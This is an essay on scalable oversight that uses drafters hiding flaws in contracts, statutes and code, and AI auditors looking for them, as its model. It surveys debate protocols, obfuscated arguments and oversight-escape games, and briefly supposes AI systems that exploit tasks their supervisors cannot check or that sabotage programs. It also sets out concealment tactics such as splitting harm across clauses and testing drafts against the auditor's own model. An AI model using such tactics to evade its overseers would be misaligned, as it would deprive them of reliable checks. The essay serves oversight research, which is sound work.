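# Contests between document drafters and AI auditors as a model of scalable oversight

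## The contest between drafter and auditor, and why it bears on overseeing AI

People who write contracts, statutes, tax filings and computer programs sometimes hide things in them, and the people who sign, vote on or run these documents increasingly use AI systems to look for what the writers hid. This contest between drafters and AI auditors is a test case for the wider problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check.

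Suppose a hospital signs a ninety-page contract for the upkeep of its ventilators. Clause 4 requires the supplier to repair any "critical fault" within four hours, day or night, and the hospital's manager reads the clause carefully and is happy with it. But a definition on page 71 limits "critical fault" to faults that the supplier has agreed in writing to treat as critical, so the supplier can choose whether the four-hour duty applies. No sentence in the contract is false, and each clause makes sense by itself. A reader can find the problem only by rereading clause 4 with the definition in mind.

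Lawyers have deliberately built the same sort of thing as a test. In *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025), volunteer lawyers made small changes to existing legislation, and the researchers then asked AI models to find the flaws these introduced. In one case the lawyers altered only some definitions. The new wording still fitted the plain English meaning of the defined phrases and would have looked unremarkable even to lawyers with some knowledge of the scheme, yet conduct that most people would expect to be illegal now fell outside the act. An expert typically took three to ten hours to make a puzzle of this kind.

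The *drafter* is whoever writes the document under review, which may be a computer program, and can be a person, an organisation or an AI system. The *auditor* examines the document for hidden or harmful content, and is usually an AI system assisting people. *Concealment* means writing a document so that a reviewer misses something that matters to them.

### What a reviewer may be facing

Plenty of things get past reviewers without anyone having concealed them. It helps to keep four cases apart.

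A *planted flaw* is a defect that someone deliberately put into a document. In 1982 the retailer Dayton-Hudson offered John Hand, a lawyer who was losing his job there, $38,000 to give up all legal claims against the company. Hand prepared his own version of the release, modelled on the company's, but it preserved his right to sue for age discrimination and breach of contract. He took it to the signing, where the company's agent signed it, and then sued on those claims. The Sixth Circuit (1985), a federal appeals court, upheld a ruling that this was fraud and that the release should mean what the company had thought it meant.

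Researchers plant flaws so that they know what the auditor ought to find. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted bugs into code and then rated AI-written critiques partly on whether they caught those bugs. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used language models to make more than 7,500 altered contracts by removing terms, making the wording vague or making one section contradict another.

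A *loophole* is a course of action that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. The person who uses it need not have written the rule or hidden anything. Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, point out that lawyers use loopholes brazenly and that failing to recommend one can be malpractice. For instance, a taxpayer who gives away the income from an asset usually still owes tax on it, but can usually avoid that tax by giving away the asset itself. Katz (2010), in *A Theory of Loopholes*, traces most loopholes to the kind of logical problem that also affects voting rules, rather than to the common explanation that no text perfectly matches its purpose. If Katz is right, more careful wording will not get rid of most loopholes.

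Rule-makers can *patch* a rule or a program, which means changing it to close a loophole or flaw they already know about. The clothing company J.Crew, short of money, used several permissions in its loan agreement to move its trademark out of its senior lenders' reach and borrow against it again. Lenders responded by writing "blockers" into later agreements. The law firm Orrick judged in *A "Trap Door" Intact* (2020) that most of these covered the manoeuvre J.Crew had used but left the wider loophole in place. Patches to statutes also tend to come slowly. Sadler and Sherburn contrast software, where a fix can go out quickly, with law, where it may have to wait for a legislature.

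Honest mistakes can do as much harm as deliberate tricks. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite a casino construction contract whose parties left out a waiver of consequential damages, the losses that follow indirectly from a breach. The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the fee under the contract. In 2013, New Zealand discovered that officials had been administering oaths of office incorrectly, which invalidated many appointments.

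A section of a long document can go unnoticed without being disguised if few people read far enough to reach it. In June 2025 Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had not known about a section in a bill she had already voted for, which would bar American states from regulating AI for ten years. The section was on pages 278 and 279, according to the Washington Examiner, and the bill ran to about 1,000 pages, according to FOX 13 News' *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill*. The Senate later removed the section by 99 votes to 1, as The Markup reported in *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

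These cases can be hard to tell apart. The supplier's lawyer may have planted the hospital's bad definition or copied it from an old template without thinking, and the words on page 71 would be the same. An auditor that points to page 71 has done its job even if it doesn't know which happened. But the motive affects what happens next, because a careless drafter goes on making the same mistakes after the auditor learns to catch them, while a drafter who means to deceive will try something else. The auditor then has to adjust. This process, in which each side responds to the other's last change, is called *co-evolution*, and it is why a good score on last year's planted flaws may not carry over to this year's.

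### Scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced scalable oversight as one of five practical research problems and illustrated it with an office-cleaning robot. The robot's owner wants an office that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection. A person could judge the work properly in that time, but nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the designers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained on that signal alone can do well by pushing the mess under the rug.

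Six years later, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used the term for the harder problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. More hours of inspection might not help with such systems, because the inspector might not understand the work. *LLM Wardens* (2026) covers both difficulties, the volume of AI output and its complexity. Here, scalable oversight likewise means supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check unaided.

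An obvious remedy is to give the supervisors an AI assistant, but then they need a reason to trust the assistant. Bowman and colleagues tested a simple version of this remedy. They gave people hard multiple-choice questions, either from specialist exams or about a story too long to read in the time allowed, and let them question a chatbot that was often wrong. People with the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without help. The experiment was small, with five people per task, one of whom the researchers excluded each time for doing too well unaided. The chatbot was also only unreliable, and was not trying to deceive anyone.

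The document contest adds a drafter who is trying to get flaws past the auditor. The drafter stands for the AI system under supervision, and the document for that system's output, such as a program, a research report or a plan. The auditor stands for the supervisors' AI assistant. The client or legislature stands for the people who must decide whether to accept the work, who can neither check all of it themselves nor be certain of their assistant. The analogy fails in some important places, but it is attractive because lawyers, tax authorities and security engineers have decades of experience with similar contests against opponents who have real money at stake. Laboratory tests of oversight mostly lack such opponents.

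Some AI systems already fill the roles of drafter and auditor. In *LLM Wardens*, one model reads a conversation between a user and a second model that may be working against the user. After each turn, the first model either sends the user private advice or stays silent. It cannot block a message, so the decision stays with the user. OpenAI has an AI reviewer that comments on proposed code changes. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that this reviewer and OpenAI's code-writing system are the same underlying model with different tasks.

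There is some disagreement about whether that reviewer counts as scalable oversight. Trębacz presents it as scalable oversight in practice, in a talk of the same title, and says it reviews every change proposed in OpenAI's internal code repositories. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. Both can be true if "protocols" means the more elaborate schemes researchers have proposed, such as having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Under the broad definition above, an AI reviewer that helps people check more code than they could read is a modest example of scalable oversight.

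### Counting what the auditor finds

An auditor can find nearly every flaw and still be useless, so it takes more than one number to describe how good it is. *Recall* is the share of real flaws that the auditor finds. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are real flaws. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean documents that it wrongly flags. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 contracts, of which 50 contain one flaw each, and raises at most one alarm per contract:

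| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with a flaw | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Clean contracts | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is 95 out of 950, or 10%. Precision is 40 out of 135, or about 30%, so a lawyer who follows up every alarm will find nothing wrong about seven times in ten. Precision also depends on how common flaws are. If half the contracts were flawed, and the auditor's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, its precision would rise to 89%.

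An auditor can achieve high recall by flagging nearly every document, whether or not it contains an error. Roy Choudhury and colleagues asked models whether a contract contained any discrepancy, and included the original contracts alongside the altered ones. On one type of alteration, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2025, had a recall of 92%, but its precision was 49% and only 48% of its answers were right. Those three figures imply that it also answered "yes" for about 95% of the untouched contracts.

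People who deploy auditors can choose how to make this trade-off. Trębacz writes that telling a model to report every possible issue in a code change gives high recall and poor precision, while telling it to report only serious bugs does the reverse. Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall in the product because they reasoned that developers will bypass a noisy tool. They consider a comment worth making only if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort of checking it plus the likely damage from a false alarm.

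Recall is also hard to measure because it depends on how many flaws there were, which nobody knows outside a test with planted flaws. When Trębacz and colleagues measured their reviewer's recall, they could count only the problems that people had already confirmed.

### Three questions inside "which side scales better"

People ask whether AI progress favours the drafter or the auditor as though this were one question. It is at least three.

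One question is what happens when both sides improve equally. This matters if everyone can buy the same models, or if one model plays both parts, as at OpenAI, where Trębacz and colleagues expect the writer and the reviewer to grow more capable in parallel. The outcome then depends on how much each role gains from the same improvement. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this by having AI models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to escape oversight and a "Guard" tries to stop it. It rated every model separately in each role, using Elo ratings (a system from chess), and compared those ratings with the model's general ability. Which role gained more depended on the game.

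The *capability gap* is the difference in general ability between drafter and auditor. AI safety researchers worry most about a gap that favours the drafter, where an older, trusted system checks a new and powerful one that nobody trusts yet. An auditor that can compete with an equally capable drafter may still lose to a much more capable one.

The remaining question is how much time and computation each side gets. Two equally able systems are not evenly matched if one gets an hour and the other a minute. A drafter can spend all its time on a single definition, while the auditor has to read the other eighty-nine pages as well. But a rich client can pay for many readings of the same contract. Trębacz and colleagues varied how much computation their reviewer could use, and found that it caught a large share of the known serious problems with a small fraction of the computation the writer had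 used. As they reduced the reviewer's computation, its performance fell faster on code written by the model than on code written by people.

A made-up example shows how the answers can differ. Each unit of general ability adds three points to an auditor's skill at finding flaws and two points to a drafter's skill at hiding them, and the side with more points wins. If both have ability 10, the auditor wins by 30 to 20, and its lead grows with every unit that both sides gain. If the drafter has ability 16 and the auditor stays at 10, the drafter wins by 32 to 30, even though each unit of ability still adds more to finding flaws than to hiding them. If the hospital then pays for several more readings of the contract, which add four points to the auditor's score, the auditor wins by 34 to 32.

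More generally, before any extra budget, an auditor of ability *g* facing a drafter who is ahead by a gap *d* leads by

3*g* − 2(*g* + *d*) = *g* − 2*d*.

If the gap in ability stays at 6 while both sides improve, the auditor starts winning once its ability passes 12. If the gap instead grows so that the drafter is always 60% more able, the auditor never wins. If the threes and twos are swapped, the drafter wins even when the two are equally able, unless someone pays for enough extra reading to make up the difference.

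## The case that detection gains more from capability

Jan Leike led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic. Leike wrote in a December 2022 post that "evaluation is easier than generation" and called this a very general principle. Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* reproduces part of the post. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Leike said more cautiously that this is true "for a lot of tasks that we care about", including alignment research.

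The case for detection combines this principle with three points about documents and their auditors. A filed document doesn't change, so an auditor can reread it many times. A concealed clause must still serve the drafter's purpose, which limits how it can be hidden. Auditors can also share what they find. If all of this holds, each gain in AI ability should help the auditor more than the drafter, and oversight should get easier as AI improves.

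### Checking and producing

Leike's main example, in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), is a language model that writes a whole codebase. A person would struggle to find the subtle bugs in it, but if a second model points out a line and an input on which that line goes wrong, the person can check it. Leike sees the same pattern in sport, where it is easier to tell who is winning than to play well, and in shopping, where people who couldn't build a smartphone can tell which one they prefer. Similarly, the hospital's manager would have to read ninety pages carefully to find the definition on page 71, but could confirm the problem in a couple of minutes by comparing that page with clause 4.

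Leike mentions exceptions from cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gives others in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes seconds to propose but years to test. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for an exam. A hospital could list what the contract must guarantee before it sees a draft, then have the auditor test each guarantee against every definition.

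The online post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a starker exception. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can always determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. One commenter defends the everyday version of the principle. Someone who can't tell whether a program stops can send it back and ask for one where the answer is obvious, much as a hospital could refuse any contract that redefines ordinary words. The commenter grants that security flaws are very hard to find, because an attacker can concentrate on one spot while the defender has to cover everything, but argues that a correct report of a flaw is usually easy to confirm. After looking at results from a competition for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, the commenter thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

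Another commenter objected that fraud is easier to catch than to commit only if nobody expects to catch most of it. The reply's writer answered that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That standard is reasonable for a tax authority, which sees many returns and can fine the people it catches, but it is less reassuring for a hospital signing one ventilator contract. A later commenter added that a person can confirm every flaw an assistant reports and still be unable to confirm that there are no more.

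Where checking is easier, the auditor gets a head start, which is different from a lead that grows. In the earlier made-up example, a head start would add a few points to the auditor's score, while the dispute is over which side's ability is multiplied by three and which by two. Leike's reason to expect the lead to grow is that people can build on each success. They train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, use it to judge harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and so on. Leike says in the talk that the difficulty is knowing when to trust the assistant. A system might recognise which tasks its supervisors cannot check, and do as it likes on those.

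Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then judge one another's solutions. Better solvers were generally better judges, as the case for detection requires. On problems of middling difficulty, judging ability rose almost linearly with solving ability. On hard problems, extra solving ability helped very little, and in mathematics judging accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

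More capable models' mistakes were also harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong mathematics solutions but only 17% of a much stronger model's. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to reason consistently from an early mistake. The solvers weren't trying to hide anything, so a drafter who was trying would presumably be at least as hard to catch.

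The head start might also shrink. Developers can improve a model by having it check its own answers and training it on the ones that pass. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a theory in which repeating this process makes the model's abilities to check and produce answers converge. It also cites one study that found no gap on a set of factual questions and another in which models produced answers better than they checked them, but it argues that neither result rules out a gap for facts.

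In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike reports that Anthropic made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack a clear right answer, despite spending a good part of 2025's scalable oversight research on them. Leike is more optimistic about alignment overall than ever before, but adds that many current methods will not work the same way once people can no longer read and understand what models write, as they still can today. Much of what a hospital wants to know about a contract is fuzzy too. An auditor can establish that page 71 narrows clause 4, but has no answer key for whether a price is fair or the supplier has too much discretion.

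### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way for a weak judge to use two strong AI assistants without trusting either. The two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Because one wins exactly when the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle for any particular setting. In a debate, the challenger chooses which claims to question, so a liar needs a good answer to every possible challenge, whereas a drafter who hides something in a long document chooses where to hide it.

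A ledger shows how much work this can save the judge. Suppose a supplier bills the hospital $700,000 for 1,024 repairs. The supplier has inflated repair number 700 from $700 to $5,700, so the true total is $695,000. The supplier and a challenger both have all the original invoices, but the judge has time to look at only one.

The supplier must first state a subtotal for each half of the ledger, and the judge checks that the two add up to $700,000. Since the total is too high, at least one subtotal must be too high. The challenger, who has added up the invoices, picks a half whose subtotal is too high. The supplier then has to split that half in two, and the process repeats.

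| Round | Repairs still in dispute | Supplier's figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1–1,024 | $700,000 | $695,000 |
| 1 | 513–1,024 | $360,000 | $355,000 |
| 2 | 513–768 | $181,000 | $176,000 |
| 3 | 641–768 | $92,000 | $87,000 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 9 | 699–700 | $6,400 | $1,400 |
| 10 | 700 | $5,700 | $700 |

Each round halves the number of repairs in dispute, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 repairs to one. The judge then checks invoice 700 and the supplier loses. In total, the judge has done ten additions and checked one invoice. A ledger of about a million entries would take only twenty rounds. A truthful supplier is safe because the figures will match the invoices whichever half the challenger picks.

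Irving and colleagues use the same method to settle how many prime numbers there are below some very large number, and they prove a general theorem about judges who work in "polynomial time", meaning the time they need grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as its square. Such a judge working alone can settle only questions that are quick to answer. With one adviser, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are quick to check once supplied. With two advisers in debate, the judge can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which covers everything a computer could work out with memory limited in the same way, however long the calculation takes. Perfect play in the board game Go, with a limit on the number of turns, is an example. A beginner cannot say which opening move is best, but can watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score.

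This is the best theoretical support for the view that detection gains more, because better debaters let the same judge decide harder questions. But the theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge follows a fixed procedure without error. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only". They also warn that a debater who is much stronger than its opponent may tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the assumption that the honest side has unlimited computing power. In its version, the honest side does better on average with limited computing time, whatever strategy the other side uses. Another difficulty is the *obfuscated argument*, which everyone knows contains an error that nobody involved can feasibly locate.

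The ledger suits debate because a wrong sum always has a wrong part. In the hospital's contract, the harm comes from a repair clause in the first half and a definition in the second, each sensible alone, so a challenger who must pick the bad half can't. Irving and colleagues say that zooming in on one point works perfectly when considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but are unsure whether it works in general. The challenger could name both passages at once, but first it has to find them, and a contract with 500 clauses has 124,750 pairs of clauses and more than 20 million sets of three. Confirming a bad pair is still quick, so harm from combined clauses mostly makes the search harder.

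A drafter can also divide harm into pieces too small for anyone to identify. If the repairs were backed only by estimates instead of invoices, the supplier could add $5 to each and collect an extra $5,120, and a judge would see nothing odd in any single estimate. Irving and colleagues describe a similar weakness in debates about simulations that involve chance. A dishonest debater can choose the random events so that each step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely.

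### Rereading a fixed text

A supplier answering questions in a meeting can adapt its story to what the hospital has already noticed, but a filed contract stays fixed. A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how much fixing an argument in advance can matter. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and tried to persuade a third, which saw only the six pixels they revealed. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest program won 74% of the time when its opponent didn't have to settle on one wrong digit, and 89% when the opponent had to commit to one at the start.

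Rereading helps most when the auditor makes different mistakes each time. An auditor with a recall of 80% misses a fifth of the flaws. Three independent readings would miss 0.2³, or 0.8%. But three readings by one model are unlikely to be independent. If it missed the flaw on page 71 because it never compares definitions with the clauses that use them, it will probably miss it again. Rereading also adds false alarms, and a false-alarm rate of 10% would rise to 27% after three independent readings.

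The hospital also has less time than a tax authority, which can return to an old filing with a better model. The hospital needs someone to service its ventilators next month, and it may be unable to fix a problem it finds after signing. The drafter can reread its drafts too, and if it can buy the hospital's auditing model, it can test each one and send only one that passes.

### Why a concealed clause has to work

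Hiding a definition helps the supplier only if the supplier can later rely on it, so the hospital has little to fear from wording so obscure that no court would read it the supplier's way. Tax schemes face a similar limit. According to *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025), a taxpayer who discloses a scheme may avoid penalties if it has a "reasonable basis" in published law, and most taxpayers avoid schemes that fall short of this. An auditor can therefore start by asking which reading of a text would save somebody money, then look for legal authority that would support it. Even a more capable drafter has to leave that support in place for the scheme to work.

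The limit is looser than it sounds, because a clause can work without winning in court. Blair-Stanek and colleagues note that many tax schemes have enough legal basis to escape penalties but would fail in court, and that the taxpayers hope nobody will audit them. Likewise, the supplier's definition may succeed if the hospital's lawyer decides that fighting it would cost more than the repair. But courts can also tighten the limit, as one did when it held John Hand to the release that Dayton-Hudson thought it was signing. An AI system that wants to sabotage a program may face hardly any limit, since it succeeds as soon as the program fails.

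### What auditors can share

When one auditor discovers a trick, others can look for it at once. Drafters have reasons to keep good tricks to themselves, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues say that tax advisers and their clients guard their planning tightly. The researchers hope AI will help governments find schemes and shut them down, and in their tests one model devised an apparently new scheme that a tax expert judged workable. A government that finds such a scheme first can shut it down before anyone uses it.

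But drafters can read whatever auditors publish. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 schemes in their test set with researchers at the IRS, the American tax authority, but published only five, partly to keep the rest from people who would use AI to design schemes. The IRS also keeps its public descriptions of schemes too vague to copy. Sharing works best within an organisation that sees many documents and can keep its findings secret. Separate hospitals that sign contracts with the same supplier may have no private way to compare those contracts.

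Knowing old tricks also helps less against a new combination. Blair-Stanek and colleagues write that novel tax schemes all use existing legal components in unexpected ways. An auditor could therefore know every component and still miss the scheme. Auditors that learn from one another may also come to share weaknesses. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* worries that if one model or a few closely related models do all the work in automated research, they will tend to make the same mistakes, with no independent group to catch them. Similarly, if every hospital used the same auditor, a supplier whose definition got past it at one hospital could probably use that definition at the rest.

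## The case that concealment gains more from capability

An auditor that finds a flaw still needs somebody to fix it, and in law that can take years. *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, bases an argument on this delay. Schneier treats the tax code as a kind of program that turns a year's financial information into a tax bill. Like other programs, it has bugs, some of them exploitable. Thousands of tax lawyers and accountants already look for these, and lobbyists get others written in on purpose, sometimes without the sponsoring legislator knowing. AI could search much faster, and across every country's tax laws at once. If it found hundreds or thousands of new loopholes, Schneier argues, no existing system of government could close them in time.

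Agencies can close some loopholes quickly. After a 2017 law capped the deduction for property taxes starting in 2018, people tried to pay their 2018 taxes early. The IRS ruled before the end of 2017 that this mostly wouldn't work. But an agency can't close a loophole that is written into the statute. Suppose a tax code contains 1,000 such loopholes that AI can find, and the legislature closes 20 a year. Closing them all will take 50 years, even if new laws add none.

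Schneier doesn't conclude that the drafter has a permanent advantage. The same tools can test a bill before it passes, so that its loopholes become public in time to be removed. The Belfer Center essay predicts a dangerous transition, because so many old laws are already in force, but adds that "defense will prevail in the end". Schneier thinks nobody knows enough to predict the wider balance between attack and defence. The argument is therefore mainly about how slowly institutions fix loopholes, and it would hold even if auditors were excellent.

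AI may also give auditors more to read. In *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) expect legislators to use AI to write longer and more intricate laws, and they warn that tools for analysing bills could also craft loopholes for private interests. Length favours a drafter who hides harm in a combination of clauses, because doubling the number of clauses roughly quadruples the number of pairs to compare. But Sanders and Schneier also expect AI to be good at catching inconsistencies, such as one disaster missing from a list that a bill otherwise repeats in full. In *AIs Hacking the Law*, Schneier (2026) still described AI's search for legal loopholes as in its early stages, though researchers had by then found new ones in German law.

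### One flaw or one discovery

A drafter who plants 20 flaws may need only one of them to survive. If the auditor catches each flaw with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that it catches all of them is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If a drafter plants 20 flaws and the auditor independently misses each one 5% of the time, at least one flaw gets through about 64% of the time. To catch all 20 with 95% probability, the auditor would have to cut its miss rate per flaw from 5% to about 0.25%. The drafter could then undo much of that improvement by planting more flaws.

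The same multiplication works against the drafter if a single discovery exposes the whole scheme. An auditor that catches each flaw with a probability of only 0.1 finds at least one of the 20 with probability

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Which sum matters depends on what the hospital does next. The supplier loses little by trying if the hospital strikes out the bad definition and signs the rest, but it loses the whole contract if the hospital refuses to sign.

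However, a drafter who fears exposure can plant fewer flaws. Suppose each surviving flaw is worth one point and a single discovery wipes out the gain. Against the weak auditor, planting 20 flaws earns about 2.4 points on average, while planting nine or ten earns 3.5. If the auditor's chance of catching each flaw rises from one in ten to one half, the drafter does best with one or two flaws and earns only 0.5 points on average. The risk of exposure therefore restrains a drafter who wants many flaws to survive much more than one who wants a single flaw to survive. The supplier needs only its definition on page 71, which the weak auditor would miss nine times in ten.

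Both calculations also assume that the auditor catches each flaw independently of the others. If all 20 flaws are of one type, which the auditor either recognises or doesn't, it catches all of them or none. The better auditor then catches them all 95% of the time instead of 36%, but the weak auditor finds at least one only 10% of the time instead of 88%.

### Limits that theorists have proved

Some limits apply however good the auditor is. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Cohen proved that no procedure can distinguish every virus from every other program by examining them. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of the verdict. The program would infect nothing if the detector labeled it a virus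 and would infect other programs if it didn't, so the verdict would be wrong either way.

The theorem assumes that the detector must give a correct yes or no for every possible program, and that programs can do anything a general-purpose computer can, including run the detector. The contradiction doesn't arise if the detector may sometimes raise a false alarm or miss a virus. Cohen noted that for any particular virus there is a scheme that catches it, and for any particular scheme there is a virus that evades it. He suggested tolerating both kinds of error to catch many viruses.

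This is a worst-case result. It requires only that, for each detector, there is one program the detector misclassifies, and such programs may be rare among those people run. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". The theorem also doesn't show that drafters gain more as AI improves, because it applies to weak and strong detectors alike. Cohen thought the outcome of co-evolution between viruses and defences was unclear in all but the simplest cases. Still, the misclassified program evades the detector because it can run the detector itself, and a supplier that tests its drafts on the hospital's own auditing model has a similar advantage.

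*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a limit that could affect typical cases too. In its model, a bank sells many financial products, each backed by a pool of loans. In the simplest version, a product pays a fixed sum unless too many of its loans default. The bank knows which classes of loan are bad. Buyers don't, though they can see which loans back each product. An honest bank would assign loans to pools at random, spreading the bad ones thinly, but a dishonest bank can concentrate them in a few pools.

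A modest excess of bad loans makes a product much more likely to fail. Suppose a pool contains 400 loans, each good loan has an even chance of defaulting, as in the model, and the product fails if more than 230 default. The product fails about 0.1% of the time if all the loans are good, and nearly half the time if 60 of them are certain to default.

A buyer with unlimited computing power could try every possible set of bad classes and check whether a few products contain suspiciously many of them. With 100 classes, 20 of them bad, there are more than 10²⁰ sets to try. The products can be drawn as a network that links each one to the classes of loan behind it, and rigging creates a patch where the links are unusually dense. Arora and colleagues assume that, for networks of certain sizes, no fast algorithm can distinguish a random network from one with such a patch planted in it. Under that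 assumption, they show that buyers with realistic computing power cannot tell rigged products from honest ones.

Nobody has proved this assumption, and Arora and colleagues say that better algorithms would weaken their results. But the assumption concerns randomly generated networks, so the objection that worst cases are rare does not apply. If the assumption is true, ordinary rigged portfolios in the model are hard to spot. It is easier to doubt that real documents resemble the model. The loans default independently, the mathematics concerns very large portfolios, and Arora and colleagues call the work "only a first step". A hospital can also check a contract by asking what each clause is for, a test that does not apply to loans assigned at random.

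Within the model, this strongly supports the view that concealment gains more from capability. Rigging stays easy as portfolios grow, but exhaustive checking quickly becomes impossible. If each extra class of loan doubled the computation needed for checking, a buyer with a thousand times as much computing power could handle only about ten more classes, and the bank could easily add that many.

Honest sellers suffer as well, because buyers who can't rule out tampering have to assume it. In one set of illustrative figures, selling loans directly costs a seller with an average number of bad ones about 6.2% of what the loans would be worth if all were good. Pooling the loans cuts the loss to about 2.3% if buyers can rule out tampering, but raises it to 8.5% if they can't. In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove tampering even after the loans default, so sellers who tamper face no threat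 of exposure.

Arora and colleagues report that more exotic products can resist this kind of tampering, because a seller would have to manipulate so many loans that known algorithms could detect it. Buyers might therefore do better to insist on such products than to examine the usual ones more closely.

### Errors that nobody can locate

Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, was meant to make such searches manageable. In the ledger example, the challenger knew which half contained the error because it had added up the invoices. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges, using physics questions among others. It found that a dishonest debater could often produce an obfuscated argument, one whose fatal error is very hard to locate.

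Barnes and Christiano had no fix for obfuscated arguments, though changes to the rules had dealt with several other tricks. One of these tricks was to make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant. They countered it by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know which part of the argument was now in dispute.

For example, multiplying 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977 is easy, but recovering the two factors is harder, and no known method is practical for numbers with many hundreds of digits. A quick test can still show that a number has factors without finding them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very long number is prime because it has no factors below some point and none above it. The honest debater knows from the test that at least one of these statements is false, but to know reliably which, it would have to be able to find the factors.

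The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest side's proof contains a mistake somewhere. A judge who checks individual steps will find every step of the honest argument correct, but also almost every step of the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and testing for primes is easy. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart, because both were long and fragile. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small final claim in order to favour the honest side.

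Suppose the supplier defends the reliability of its ventilators with an argument of 1,000 steps, and a single wrong step is enough to ruin the conclusion. If exactly one step is wrong, a judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Now suppose that the conclusion fails only if at least 100 steps are wrong. If it does fail, 50 random checks will find a mistake more than 99% of the time.

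Barnes and Christiano infer that a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough or robust enough for random checking to work, and they believe many important decisions have no such argument. An expert's confidence can be justified by long experience, yet the expert may be unable to turn those reasons into steps a layperson can check. This makes debate much less powerful than it seemed. A judge could settle any question in the huge class PSPACE if the debaters had unlimited computing power, but if they are limited to fast computation, the judge can trust roughly those conclusions that come with a proof the judge could check quickly anyway.

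Obfuscated arguments also give a drafter an unusual advantage, because the drafter can use one without knowing where it goes wrong. The supplier, by contrast, had to know what the definition on page 71 did.

### Estimating where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest challenger no longer has to find the error. One AI system, the prover, defends a claim by splitting it into subclaims. Another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, claims that its probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. After the last round, a person judges the small claim that remains.

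The prover scores in proportion to the estimator's error if it has named the direction of that error correctly, and loses points if it has named the wrong one. It can also score when the estimator's probabilities for a set of subclaims are inconsistent with the probability the estimator previously gave the claim they support.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can rate the whole claim as false while giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points the rest of the time. Its average gain is

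0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review. A reviewer may be unable to find a bug but can often say where bugs are likely, and the programmer then has to supply enough tests to ease the reviewer's doubts.

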